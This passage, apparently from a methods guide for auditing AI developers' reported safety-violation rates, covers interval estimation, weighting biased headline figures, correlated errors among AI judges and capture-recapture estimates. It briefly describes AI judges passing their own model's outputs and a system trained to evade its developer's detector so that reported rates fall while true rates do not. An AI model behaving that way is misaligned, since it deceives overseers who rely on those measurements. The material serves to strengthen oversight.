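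The audit described earlier found seven missed violations and one false flag. For these results, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval for the true rate of 0.22% to 0.78%, which excludes the published 0.20%. Gaffke's interval is about 0.18% to 0.88%, which includes it. The wider interval is more believable because, if the developer's misses and false flags were equally common, the published rate would be correct and eight errors would still split at least seven to one, in one direction or the other, about 7% of the time.

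Intervals with guaranteed coverage are usually wider than those without it. Abraham compared nine intervals on data with three possible values and samples of up to 30. Gaffke's was the narrowest of those that achieved their stated coverage. It was 17–20% narrower than the next narrowest, which came from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). In that method, an imaginary gambler bets against each candidate average. At the 95% level, the method rules out a candidate once the gambler has multiplied the initial stake by 20, which would rarely happen if the candidate were correct. The standard normal interval was narrower than both, but for some distributions it contained the true average only 31% of the time with 30 cases and 6% of the time with five.

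An auditor can calculate a conservative upper bound on the true violation rate without special software. The true rate is the reported rate plus the rate of missed violations minus the rate of false flags, so it can't exceed the sum of the first two. Seven missed violations in 2,000 sessions give an exact 95% upper bound of about 0.66% on the rate of misses. Adding the published 0.20% gives an upper bound of about 0.86% on the true rate. If the auditor had found no missed violations, the rule of three would give 0.20% + 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.35%.

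## Combining an audit with a headline figure when the sources are correlated

The difference estimator needs the developer's verdict on every session. When a developer publishes only a headline figure, the auditor can only take a weighted average of the developer's rate and the rate in the audit sample. The best weights depend on how biased the headline figure could be. If both rates come from samples, the weights also depend on how correlated their random errors are.

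### Weighting by a bound on the bias

Suppose the developer calculated its headline figure from the whole log, so it has practically no random error, but it may be biased by up to B in either direction. The audit is unbiased and has variance a. The auditor puts weight w on the audit:

estimate = w × audit + (1 − w) × headline figure

The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. Here all the variance comes from the audit and all the bias from the headline figure, so the mean squared error is at most:

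w²a + (1 − w)²B²

This is smallest when wa = (1 − w)B², which gives:

w = B² ÷ (a + B²)

With that weight, the mean squared error is at most aB² ÷ (a + B²), which is always less than a. Its square root can be compared directly with a standard error.

In the invented example, 2,000 audits have a standard error of 0.158 percentage points. With B = 0.30, the auditor puts 78% of the weight on the audit, and the error is at most 0.140 points, about the same as adding 550 audits would achieve. With B = 0.05, the auditor puts 9% of the weight on the audit, and the error is at most 0.048 points. Matching that with audits alone would take about 22,000 in total.

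The improvement from 0.140 to 0.048 comes entirely from the choice of B, since the auditor reads the same 2,000 sessions in both cases. The invented headline figure is 0.30 points too low, so an auditor who assumed B = 0.05 would be badly wrong.

| Invented example: assumed B (points) | Weight on the audit | Guaranteed error if B is right | Actual error | Largest bias at which combining still helps |
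|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | 0.048 | 0.273 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 29% | 0.084 | 0.219 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 62% | 0.124 | 0.151 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 78% | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 94% | 0.153 | 0.149 | 0.86 |

The last column is √(a + 2B²). A bound that is slightly too low does little harm. With B = 0.20, the combination still has a smaller error than the audit alone, although its stated error is too small. Using a bound that is far too low is much worse than ignoring the headline figure, while using one that is too high only gives up some of the possible gain.

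An auditor might get B from prior knowledge of the developer's detector. If an earlier audit showed that the invented detector catches at least 32% of violations, and it has not got worse since, the true rate is at most 0.20% ÷ 0.32, or about 0.63%. The headline figure is then at most 0.43 percentage points too low. It can't be more than 0.20 points too high, because no rate is below zero. Using B = 0.43 gives a guaranteed error of 0.148 points, a small but defensible improvement on 0.158.

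Knowing the direction of the bias helps more. Suppose the auditor knew that the headline figure was between 0 and 0.30 points too low. Adding 0.15 to it would leave a bias of at most 0.15 either way, and the guaranteed error would fall from 0.140 to 0.109 points.

Economists face the same choice when they estimate how the economy responds to a shock, such as a tax change. One common method has little bias but a lot of random error, and another is more precise but relies on a model that may be wrong. *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent* (Montiel Olea and Zubova, 2026) bounds the bias of the second method by assuming that the part missing from its model explains at most 1% of the leftover variation. Even with this tight limit, the best weighted average puts about 70% of its weight on the less biased method.

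More complicated rules can do slightly better than a weighted average. Montiel Olea and Zubova cite a proof that, in problems of this kind, no rule can reduce the worst-case mean squared error of the best weighted average by more than 20%. In the invented example with B = 0.30, a more complicated rule would lower the error from 0.140 to 0.125 points at best.

### Why the audit can't supply its own bound

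Setting B equal to the observed gap between the audit and the headline figure is risky because the gap is a noisy estimate of the bias. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* that, when the two estimates are independent, the variance of the gap is the sum of their variances. The bias is then at least as hard to estimate as the quantity the auditor wanted to measure. In the invented example, the audit and the gap both have a standard error of 0.158 points.

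If the auditor used the gap as B in every audit, the error in the invented example would be about 0.17 points, which is larger than if the auditor ignored the headline figure. When an audit result is too low by chance, the gap is also too small, so the formula gives the headline figure too much weight. For example, six violations instead of the expected ten would give an audit result of 0.30% and a gap of 0.10 points. The formula would then put 71% of the weight on the headline figure, for an estimate of 0.23%.

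Testing for bias first is even worse. Suppose the auditor reports the headline figure unless it differs from the audit by more than 1.96 standard errors. In the invented example, the test would miss the bias about 58% of the time, and in those cases the auditor would report 0.20%. The error of this procedure is about 0.26 points.

Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, give a real example from research on newspapers and American elections. A nearly unbiased method estimated that an additional newspaper raised turnout by 0.43 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.14. A more precise but possibly biased method gave 0.26, with a standard error of 0.09. The difference was not statistically significant, so an ordinary test would have favoured the second estimate. Their method gives 0.36. It aims to do nearly as well, at every level of bias, as someone who knew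 the best bound on the bias, but its mean squared error can be up to 39% higher than that of the unbiased estimate alone.

This method is less attractive for an auditor whose headline figure comes from a whole log. Armstrong and colleagues warn that when the biased estimate is far more precise than the unbiased one, their method gives the biased one heavy weight and can be badly wrong. In such cases, they suggest limiting the worst-case mean squared error, for example to 50% above that of the unbiased estimate.

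No method can remove the trade-off altogether. Oberst and colleagues explain that a biased estimate with no limit on its bias could be an arbitrary constant, and that no way of using it beats the unbiased estimate at every possible bias. The limit is even stricter for confidence intervals. According to Armstrong and colleagues, any interval that is valid whatever the bias must be about as long, on average, as the interval from the unbiased estimate alone, even when the bias is zero.

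An auditor who can't justify a single value of B can publish intervals for several values and let readers choose. *Introducing the b-value* (Lin, Bickel and Ding, 2026) recommends doing this and stating the bias at which the conclusion would change.

Suppose the auditor in the invented example finds ten violations in 2,000 sessions and has decided in advance to give the audit and the headline figure equal weight. The combined estimate is 0.35%, and it includes half of any bias in the headline figure.

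| Invented example | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| Audit alone | 0.19% to 0.81% |
| Combined, B = 0 | 0.20% to 0.50% |
| Combined, B = 0.10 | 0.17% to 0.53% |
| Combined, B = 0.30 | 0.07% to 0.63% |

If a standard required a rate below 0.60%, the audit alone could not show that the developer met it. The combined estimate could, but only to readers who accept that the headline figure's bias is less than about 0.24 points. This tipping point is the b-value, which Lin and colleagues express as a multiple of the unbiased estimate's standard error, here about 1.5. In this invented example the bias is 0.30 points, so certifying the developer on the combined estimate would rely on a false assumption, even though the true rate of 0.50% meets the standard.

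Lin and colleagues prefer a rule called soft thresholding to fixed weights. The rule moves the unbiased estimate towards the biased one by no more than a set number of standard errors, which limits how much error a very inaccurate headline figure can add.

### Two unbiased estimates with correlated errors

A headline figure may also be an unbiased estimate with its own random error. It could come from a hand-labelled sample, as Meta's prevalence figures do. If the labels were accurate, the figure would differ from the truth only by chance.

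The auditor's random error would be related to the developer's if they had read some of the same sessions. Suppose they read n₁ and n₂ sessions, with m in common, and agree on the shared ones. An unusual number of violations among the shared sessions pushes both rates in the same direction, and the correlation between their errors is:

ρ = m ÷ √(n₁n₂)

Two independent random samples of 2,000 from a log of a million sessions would have about four sessions in common, so their correlation would be only 0.002. But if the auditor had drawn some cases from the developer's test set and 880 sessions appeared in both samples, the correlation would be 0.44.

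Let the two estimates have standard errors σ₁ and σ₂, and put weight w on the first. The variance of the weighted average is:

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Substituting this weight back in gives the combined variance:

σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Statisticians call the result the best linear unbiased estimate because it has the smallest variance of any weighted average whose expected value is correct. With equal standard errors, the best weights are one half each, and the combined variance is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either source. At a correlation of 0.44, the combined variance is 72% of a single source's, compared with 50% if the sources were independent.

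An auditor who can identify the shared sessions should pool the two samples and count each session once, which is simpler than combining the published rates. Lyons and Chapon (2018), in *Combining parameter values or p-values*, advise going back to the original data where possible instead of combining results. The two samples with 880 sessions in common contain 3,120 different sessions. Pooling them leaves 64% of the variance of a single sample's rate, compared with 72% for averaging the two published rates, which counts the shared sessions twice.

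The formulas also assume that the auditor knows the true standard errors. Lyons and Chapon illustrate the problem with a deliberately absurd example in which a cosmic-ray detector counts 100 particles one week and one the next. The usual formula estimates the errors as 10 and 1, so the low count gets a hundred times the weight of the high count, and the combined estimate is about 2 particles a week. Because both weeks had the same true error, the sensible answer is the simple average, 50.5.

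The same problem can make an AI system look safer than it is. If two auditors each read 2,000 different sessions, and one finds 5 violations and the other finds 15, their rates are 0.25% and 0.75%. Weights based on the estimated variances give a combined rate of 0.38%, while pooling the sessions gives 0.50%. An auditor using a bias bound can avoid this by calculating *a* from the highest violation rate the bound allows instead of the rate in the sample.

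A headline figure can have bias and correlated random error at the same time. The best weight on it is then, with σ₁ for the audit and σ₂ for the headline figure:

(σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (B² + σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Oberst and colleagues give this formula with the actual bias in place of B. With both standard errors at 0.158 points, a correlation of 0.44, and B = 0.10, the headline figure gets 37% of the weight and the error is at most 0.141 points. The error would be 0.134 points if the headline figure were known to be unbiased.

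### When a source gets a negative weight

If the second source is less precise, its weight falls as the correlation rises. The weight reaches zero when ρ = σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller standard error to the larger, and is negative at higher correlations. The table shows two unbiased estimates with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.20 points.

| Correlation | Weight on the less precise source | Combined standard error (points) |
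|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.089 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.097 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.80 | −0.33 | 0.089 |
| 0.95 | −0.75 | 0.057 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |

A negative weight puts the combined estimate outside the range of the two original estimates. Valassi and Chierici (2013), in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, give an example with measurements of 99 ± 4 and 101 ± 8 and a correlation of 0.875. The best estimate is 1.5 × 99 − 0.5 × 101 = 98, with a standard error of 3.16.

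If the correlation is right, it is sensible for the combined estimate to fall outside the range of the two sources, even though this looks like a mistake. Lyons and Chapon explain that, with such a high correlation, both estimates probably err in the same direction and the less precise one is probably further from the truth. The best estimate therefore lies beyond the more precise one, on the side away from the less precise one.

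Overlapping cases alone can't produce a negative weight. The overlap is greatest when the smaller sample is entirely contained in the larger one, and the correlation then equals the ratio of the standard errors. The smaller sample gets zero weight because the larger one already includes all its sessions. A negative weight requires a shared disturbance that affects the less precise source more. For example, the developer and the auditor might both test a system on the same few randomly chosen days, with heavy traffic affecting the developer's test more.

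Negative weights are risky when the correlation is uncertain. If the auditor in the table assumed a correlation of 0.95 when it was actually 0.50, they would report a standard error of 0.057 points. The true standard error would be 0.164, larger than if they had used the first source alone or averaged the two equally. Lyons and Chapon advise against combining highly correlated analyses of much the same data. They recommend choosing one method by its expected precision before seeing the results, and using the others as checks.

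### Why assuming full correlation isn't always cautious

Particle physicists often combine measurements that share a source of error, such as an imperfectly calibrated detector. When they can't measure the correlation, some assume it is 100% and call this conservative. Valassi and Chierici object that it can make the combined error too small. In the table above, full correlation gives a standard error of zero. If the actual correlation were 0.50, the same weights would give a standard error of 0.20 points.

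The assumption is safe if the auditor fixes positive weights in advance, because a higher correlation then always raises the variance. It becomes unsafe when the auditor uses the assumed correlation to choose the weights and one of them comes out negative.

Valassi and Chierici derive a condition for when full correlation is the most cautious assumption about two measurements' errors from a shared source. Suppose an audit has a standard error of 0.10 points, made up of a shared part of 0.08 and an independent part of 0.06. Full correlation between the shared parts is the most cautious assumption as long as the shared part of the headline figure's error is below 0.10² ÷ 0.08 = 0.125 points. If that part were 0.20, the most cautious correlation would be 0.625, and the audit would get all the weight.

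Physicists disagree about what to do when uncertain correlations give some measurements negative weights. Valassi and Chierici suggest dropping those measurements or scaling down the correlations until the combined error is as large as possible. Nisius (2014), in *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable*, argues that dropping the measurements ignores what the correlation implies about where the true value lies, and that scaling all the correlations together treats unrelated sources of error as if they were linked.

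Nisius also criticises the common remedy of treating the smaller of the two errors from each source of error as fully shared and the rest of the larger one as independent. This keeps the weights from going negative, but it can reduce the correlation so far that the stated error falls. An auditor with only two numbers and little idea of their correlation can avoid these problems most simply by using the more precise number alone.

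### Guarantees when the correlation is unknown

For fixed weights between 0 and 1, the variance is greatest when ρ = 1. The standard error of the combined estimate is therefore at most:

wσ₁ + (1 − w)σ₂

This bound is a weighted average of the two standard errors, so it can't be smaller than the standard error of the more precise source. Averaging two estimates with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.20 points guarantees only that the result's standard error is at most 0.15 points. Negative weights give a worse guarantee, because the correlation could also be negative. A combination might still be more precise than either source alone, but the auditor can't promise that without knowing something about the correlation.

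The two estimates alone provide almost no information about the correlation between the sources. Rates as close as 0.48% and 0.52% could come from independent samples or from samples that share most of their sessions.

Engineers have the same problem when they combine position estimates from several robots or sensors that may have used some of the same data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating such estimates as independent makes the result overconfident. It recommends a method called covariance intersection. For a single quantity, the method chooses a number ω between 0 and 1 and states a variance V such that:

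1/V = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

The combined estimate is V × (ωx₁/σ₁² + (1 − ω)x₂/σ₂²), where x₁ and x₂ are the original estimates. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that V is never too small, whatever the correlation, provided σ₁² and σ₂² were not too small. But V always lies between σ₁² and σ₂², so for a single safety metric it is best to give all the weight to the more precise source.

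A better choice of weights can't avoid this. Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025) prove in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* that covariance intersection is optimal among all unbiased linear combinations that are guaranteed not to understate the error when the correlation is unknown.

Covariance intersection is more useful when each source is more precise for a different quantity. Suppose a developer has two products, and the auditor wants the total violation rate, with each product's violations counted as a share of all sessions. The developer's figures have standard errors of 0.10 percentage points for the first product and 0.30 for the second, while the audit's are 0.30 and 0.10. Within each source, the two errors are independent.

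| Method | Guaranteed standard error of the total (points) |
|---|---|
| Either source alone | 0.32 |
| More precise source for each product | 0.20 |
| Covariance intersection with ω = 0.5 | 0.19 |

For each product, covariance intersection puts 90% of the weight on the more precise source and 10% on the other. Most of the gain over using a single source comes from choosing the better figure for each product. Covariance intersection adds only a small further gain, but it does so whatever the correlation between the developer's errors and the auditor's.

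### What a cap on the correlation buys

Combining two estimates of a single rate can be guaranteed to reduce variance if the auditor can show that their correlation is no higher than some cap. With two equally precise sources and equal weights, a cap of r leaves at most (1 + r)/2 of the variance of either source alone. A cap of 0.44 leaves at most 72%, which is the same reduction an auditor who has read 2,000 sessions would get from reading about 780 more. A cap of 0.80 leaves up to 90%.

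A cap on the correlation guarantees much less improvement when the sources differ in precision. If the second standard error is twice the first, a cap of 0.44 guarantees only that the combined variance is at most 99.6% of the better source's, and a cap of 0.50 or more does not guarantee any improvement. To guarantee an improvement, the cap has to be below the ratio of the smaller standard error to the larger.

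One way to limit the possible correlation between the two sources' errors is to count the sessions they share. The developer could let the auditor compare session identifiers without revealing its own verdicts. If each had read 2,000 sessions and at most 880 matched, overlap could account for a correlation of at most 0.44. This limit doesn't cover correlation from other causes, such as testing on the same days or making mistakes for a common reason.

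Another way is to separate each source's variance into a part that may be shared and a part known to be independent. If two equally precise sources could share at most 44% of their variance, their correlation can't exceed 0.44. *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) proves that a version of covariance intersection that uses this separation gives the best possible guarantee for two sources. In this example, it also leaves 72% of a single source's variance.

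*Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2025) considers sources whose errors include an identical disturbance of unknown size, and finds that knowing this doesn't improve the best single guarantee. For one metric, this is because the disturbance could account for all the error in the more precise source. The correlation would then equal the ratio of the standard errors, and at that correlation the other source adds nothing.

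Auditors can often improve the combined estimate more by reducing the correlation between the sources than by estimating it. Nisius (2020), in *BLUE*, a description of software for such combinations, observes that lowering the correlation usually improves the result more than making the weaker source more precise. With standard errors of 0.10 and 0.20 points and a correlation of 0.25, the combined standard error is 0.097. Making the sources independent would reduce it to 0.089, while improving the weaker source's standard error from 0.20 to 0.15 would reduce it only to 0.092. If the weaker source were a random sample of sessions, that improvement would require 78% more sessions.

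## Mistakes that the auditor and the developer share

An auditor may overlook the same violations as the developer, and a larger sample does not correct this. Suppose the auditor in the invented example confirms the 1,600 violations that the developer caught and rejects its 400 false flags, but misses half of the 3,400 violations that the developer missed. Over the whole log, this auditor would count 1,600 + 1,700 = 3,300 violations. The audit's estimate would therefore converge on 0.33% instead of the true 0.50%, whether or not it uses the developer's verdicts.

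More audits would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong figure. With 2,000 audits, a typical 95% interval from the difference estimator would run from 0.13% to 0.53%, which includes the true rate. With 20,000, it would run from 0.27% to 0.39%, which excludes the true rate.

High agreement between the auditor and the developer does not rule out shared mistakes, because agreement rises as they share more of them. A perfect auditor would disagree with the hypothetical developer on 3,800 of the million sessions. The auditor who misses 1,700 of the same violations as the developer would disagree on only 2,100, and an auditor who copied the developer's verdicts would never disagree.

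Agreement between the auditor and the developer measures accuracy only if their mistakes are unrelated. If the auditor missed 1,700 violations independently of the developer, about 540 of them would be among the 1,600 that the developer caught. The auditor could then re-examine those sessions and discover that it had missed violations. If the developer also missed all 1,700, the auditor would have caught everything the developer caught and would appear to have missed nothing.

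### Where shared mistakes come from

The developer and the auditor may use the same AI model as a judge. When Fogliato and colleagues had three models judge conversations with Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 passed 50% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 67% and Grok 4.3 itself passed 97%. Two organisations that relied on Grok 4.3 would probably agree on a figure near 97%. Running one judge repeatedly doesn't reveal how much it differs from other judges. In five runs on the same 120 conversations with GPT-5.5, the GPT-5.5 judge passed between 81% and 83%, while Grok 4.3 passed 95%.

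An auditor who uses the developer's test set can repeat a score that was inflated by luck. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) considers a developer that scores 100 equally good versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest score. If the errors in the scores are independent, the winning score will be about 2.5 standard errors too high on average. An auditor who reruns the same cases on the winning version may largely reproduce that score, whereas fresh cases would reveal that it was too high. The paper also surveys 90 studies of AI systems that their developers describe as recursively self-improving. Only 60% of the studies reported results on tasks that were not used to choose the final system.

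When the developer and the auditor use the same logs, anything missing from the logs is missing from both of their assessments. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a verification company that recorded the content of 3,413 public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read them only in part. In 74 of those cases, its software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read. If a similar limit cut off an agent's transcripts, neither the developer nor the auditor would see a violation that came after the cutoff. A hash or digital signature on the log wouldn't reveal the gap.

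Some cases are hard for everyone, so even people who share no tools or data can make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program had to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran each one on a million random cases.

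The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with the computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

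Knight and Leveson could detect these shared failures because they compared every output with that of a separate, heavily tested program. In two earlier experiments, researchers counted an output as correct whenever two programs agreed, so they would have missed any mistake that both programs made.

Published agreement rates for AI judges can leave out the hard cases. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compares an AI judge's pass or fail verdicts on agents' tasks with human verdicts. Its headline discrepancy rate excludes tasks that people gave no verdict on, often because they were hard even for a person to assess. It also counts two "fail" verdicts as agreement when the person rated a malicious task as partly completed and the judge rated it as fully completed.

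### How much of the bias the auditor inherits

Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe an audit that shares the developer's bias with a simple model:

audit error = κ × developer's bias + noise

They write κ as λ, which is also the usual symbol for the weight on a self-report. A κ of 0 means the auditor's errors are unrelated to the developer's bias, and a κ of 1 means the auditor inherits all of that bias, for example by using the same judge in the same way. In the invented example, the developer's bias is −0.30 percentage points and the auditor's is −0.17, so κ is about 0.57. It would be exactly 0.5 if the auditor also accepted half of the 400 false flags.

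An auditor who knew κ could remove the inherited bias. The gap between the audited and reported rates is, apart from noise, 1 − κ times the amount by which the developer understates the true rate. Therefore:

true rate = reported rate + (audited rate − reported rate) ÷ (1 − κ)

The invented developer reports 0.20% and the audit gives 0.33%. These two figures fit any of the following:

| κ | Implied true rate |
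|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33% |
| 0.25 | 0.37% |
| 0.50 | 0.46% |
| 0.57 (correct) | 0.50% |
| 0.80 | 0.85% |
| 0.90 | 1.50% |

The two rates don't show which row is right. Chen, Zhu and Zheng conclude that estimating κ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the developer's bias.

Using a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee a κ of zero. In one experiment, a model learned from its own judgements of its answers. The judge accepted more and more of the answers, while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. Judges from other model families accepted the wrong answers too.

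The same experiment illustrates a danger in comparing versions of a system. If the developer's bias is constant, it cancels out. But if the hypothetical developer trained a new version to avoid its own detector, the reported rate might fall from 0.20% to 0.10% while the true rate stayed at 0.50%, so the bias would grow from −0.30 to −0.40 percentage points. An auditor with a κ of 0.57 would see the rate fall from 0.33% to about 0.27% and wrongly confirm an improvement.

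### The chance that both miss a violation

Suppose the developer misses a violation with probability p₁ and the auditor misses it with probability p₂. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability p₁p₂. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The second term is the covariance of the two misses. Here ρ is the correlation between mistakes about individual violations, not between random errors in two published rates. In the invented example, the developer misses 68% of violations and the auditor misses 34%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 23% of the violations, or 1,156. They actually both miss 1,700, or 34%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.49.

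The covariance between the auditor's and the developer's mistakes matters most when both are accurate. If each misses 10% of violations, both miss the same violation in 1% of all cases when their misses are independent, and in about 5% when the correlation is 0.44.

Ghanem and Al-Bander derive the figure of 0.44 from a report that nine AI judges were worth roughly two independent votes. Kohli (2026) made the original measurement in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, testing nine models from seven families. In the main experiment, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct.

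The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel had 2.18 effective votes (nine divided by the design effect, 1 + 8 × 0.391). Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.440 and the panel had 1.99 effective votes.

All nine judges agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it looked. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

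People often disagreed about the sentences too, which suggests that some were ambiguous, but difficulty measured by human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. Kohli estimated this by simulating independent judges with the real judges' error rates at three levels of human disagreement. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. Difficulty could still explain more of the shortfall, because a sentence can be easy for people and hard for language models.

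Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors. Pairs from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors may be even more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their average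 accuracy was only 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

Weaker models made more mistakes, but different ones. The correlation between a leading model's errors and those of a small open-weight model averaged 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective votes on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges. An auditor who wants accurate verdicts might therefore prefer the strong judges and use the weaker ones to look for mistakes that the strong ones share.

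### A floor that more auditors can't lower

Reliability engineers have a model for failures that defeat several safeguards at once, and Ghanem and Al-Bander apply it to AI auditors. With probability γ, a common cause makes every reviewer miss a violation. An attack that fools a whole family of models might do this. Otherwise, each reviewer misses it independently with probability q. One reviewer's chance of missing the violation is then:

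p = γ + (1 − γ)q

The chance that all k reviewers miss it is:

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

As k grows, the second term vanishes and γ remains. In the invented example, if every available auditor missed the same 1,700 violations, a thousand auditors would still arrive at 0.33%.

With p = 10% and a correlation of 0.44, the common-cause model gives γ ≈ 4.6%, so almost half of each reviewer's misses would have a common cause. In an international standard for safety equipment, the expected share for electronic systems of different designs is 0.5–5%.

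This floor is an upper limit on what the data imply, not an estimate. In another model, each violation has its own difficulty and reviewers miss it independently at that level of difficulty. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that both models can fit the same p and ρ exactly:

| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, common-cause model | All miss, varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
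| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | practically 0% | 4.64% | 0.94% |

An auditor can't distinguish the last two columns using data on pairs of reviewers. To find out whether more reviewers would help, the auditor has to measure how often three or more miss the same violation.

If there is a floor, replacing a reviewer can do more good than adding one. A developer and one unrelated auditor, each with a miss rate of 10%, would both miss only 1% of violations, while similar reviewers with a floor of 4.6% would all miss at least 4.6%, however many there were. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that 1% is an ideal. For violations that no fixed rule can settle, their best arrangement combines models from several vendors with a rule-checking program and still misses 1.4%, a figure that depends on a value they assumed.

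### Capture and recapture

The overlap between two sources can indicate how many violations neither has found. Ecologists use this idea to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in a later catch are marked.

In the invented example, suppose user complaints identify 1,000 of the log's violations, including 320 of the 1,600 that the developer found. The complaints therefore cover 20% of the developer's violations. If complaints are unrelated to the developer's detector, they should also cover about 20% of all violations, so the total is 1,000 ÷ 0.20 = 5,000. In general:

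estimated total = (found by the developer × found by the second source) ÷ found by both

If the overlap were 640, the estimate would be 1,600 × 1,000 ÷ 640 = 2,500. There might really be fewer violations, or there might still be 5,000, with the sources tending to find the same ones. The second case requires a correlation of only 0.34.

Positive dependence of this kind makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, and the overlap is the denominator, so the estimate is too low. An auditor who suspects positive dependence can reasonably read 2,500 as "probably at least 2,500". Negative dependence makes the estimate too high. If users complained mainly about violations that the detector had missed, the overlap might be 160 and the estimate 10,000.

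Dependence also makes the estimate look more precise. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a slightly adjusted formula with a standard error. With that method, an overlap of 320 gives a 95% interval of about 4,590 to 5,390 violations. An overlap of 640 gives an interval of about 2,410 to 2,590, less than a quarter as wide. If the true total is 5,000, the narrower interval is far below it.

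The Dutch study lists four conditions for the method:

- The population is closed, meaning that it is clear which cases belong to it.
- The two lists can be matched reliably.
- Neither source relies on the other.
- Every case has the same chance of appearing in a given source.

Health registers often don't meet the condition that neither source relies on the other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the doctors who code a diagnosis in the French hospital database are often also responsible for reporting the case to other registers. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a complaints team that searches flagged sessions for violations.

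Unequal chances of detection can cause trouble even when the sources never interact. Suppose 1,000 of the invented example's violations are blatant and 4,000 are subtle:

| Invented example | True number | Found by the developer | Found by complaints | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 1,000 | 800 | 600 | 480 | 1,000 |
| Subtle | 4,000 | 800 | 400 | 80 | 4,000 |
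| All, in one calculation | 5,000 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 560 | 2,857 |

Within each group, the sources find violations independently and the method gives the right answer. When the groups are combined, the overlap is 560 and the estimate falls to 2,857, because both sources find the blatant cases more easily. An auditor who can sort the violations by difficulty should estimate each group separately.

The auditor must also remove false flags before counting. If the developer's list still included its 400 harmless sessions and the overlap were 320, the estimate would be 2,000 × 1,000 ÷ 320 = 6,250.

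*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes that two sources aren't enough to test directly for dependence between them. The French review strongly recommends using at least three for this reason. However many sources there are, the auditor can't learn anything from their overlap about a kind of violation that none of them could detect.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) uses a related idea to correct for the errors of three or more AI judges without any trusted answers. The classical version assumes that the judges' errors are unrelated once the true answer is fixed, which fails when some texts are hard for every judge. The paper's version allows shared difficulty as long as observed features of the text, such as its complexity, account for it. With more than three judges, an auditor can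 test statistically whether this weaker assumption fits the data.

### Measuring the overlap in errors

To measure shared error directly, the auditor needs some cases with known answers. A program can supply the answers for some violations, for example by checking whether an agent deleted a file. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also suggest using a fixed set of labelled cases or a panel of experts whose agreement has been measured.

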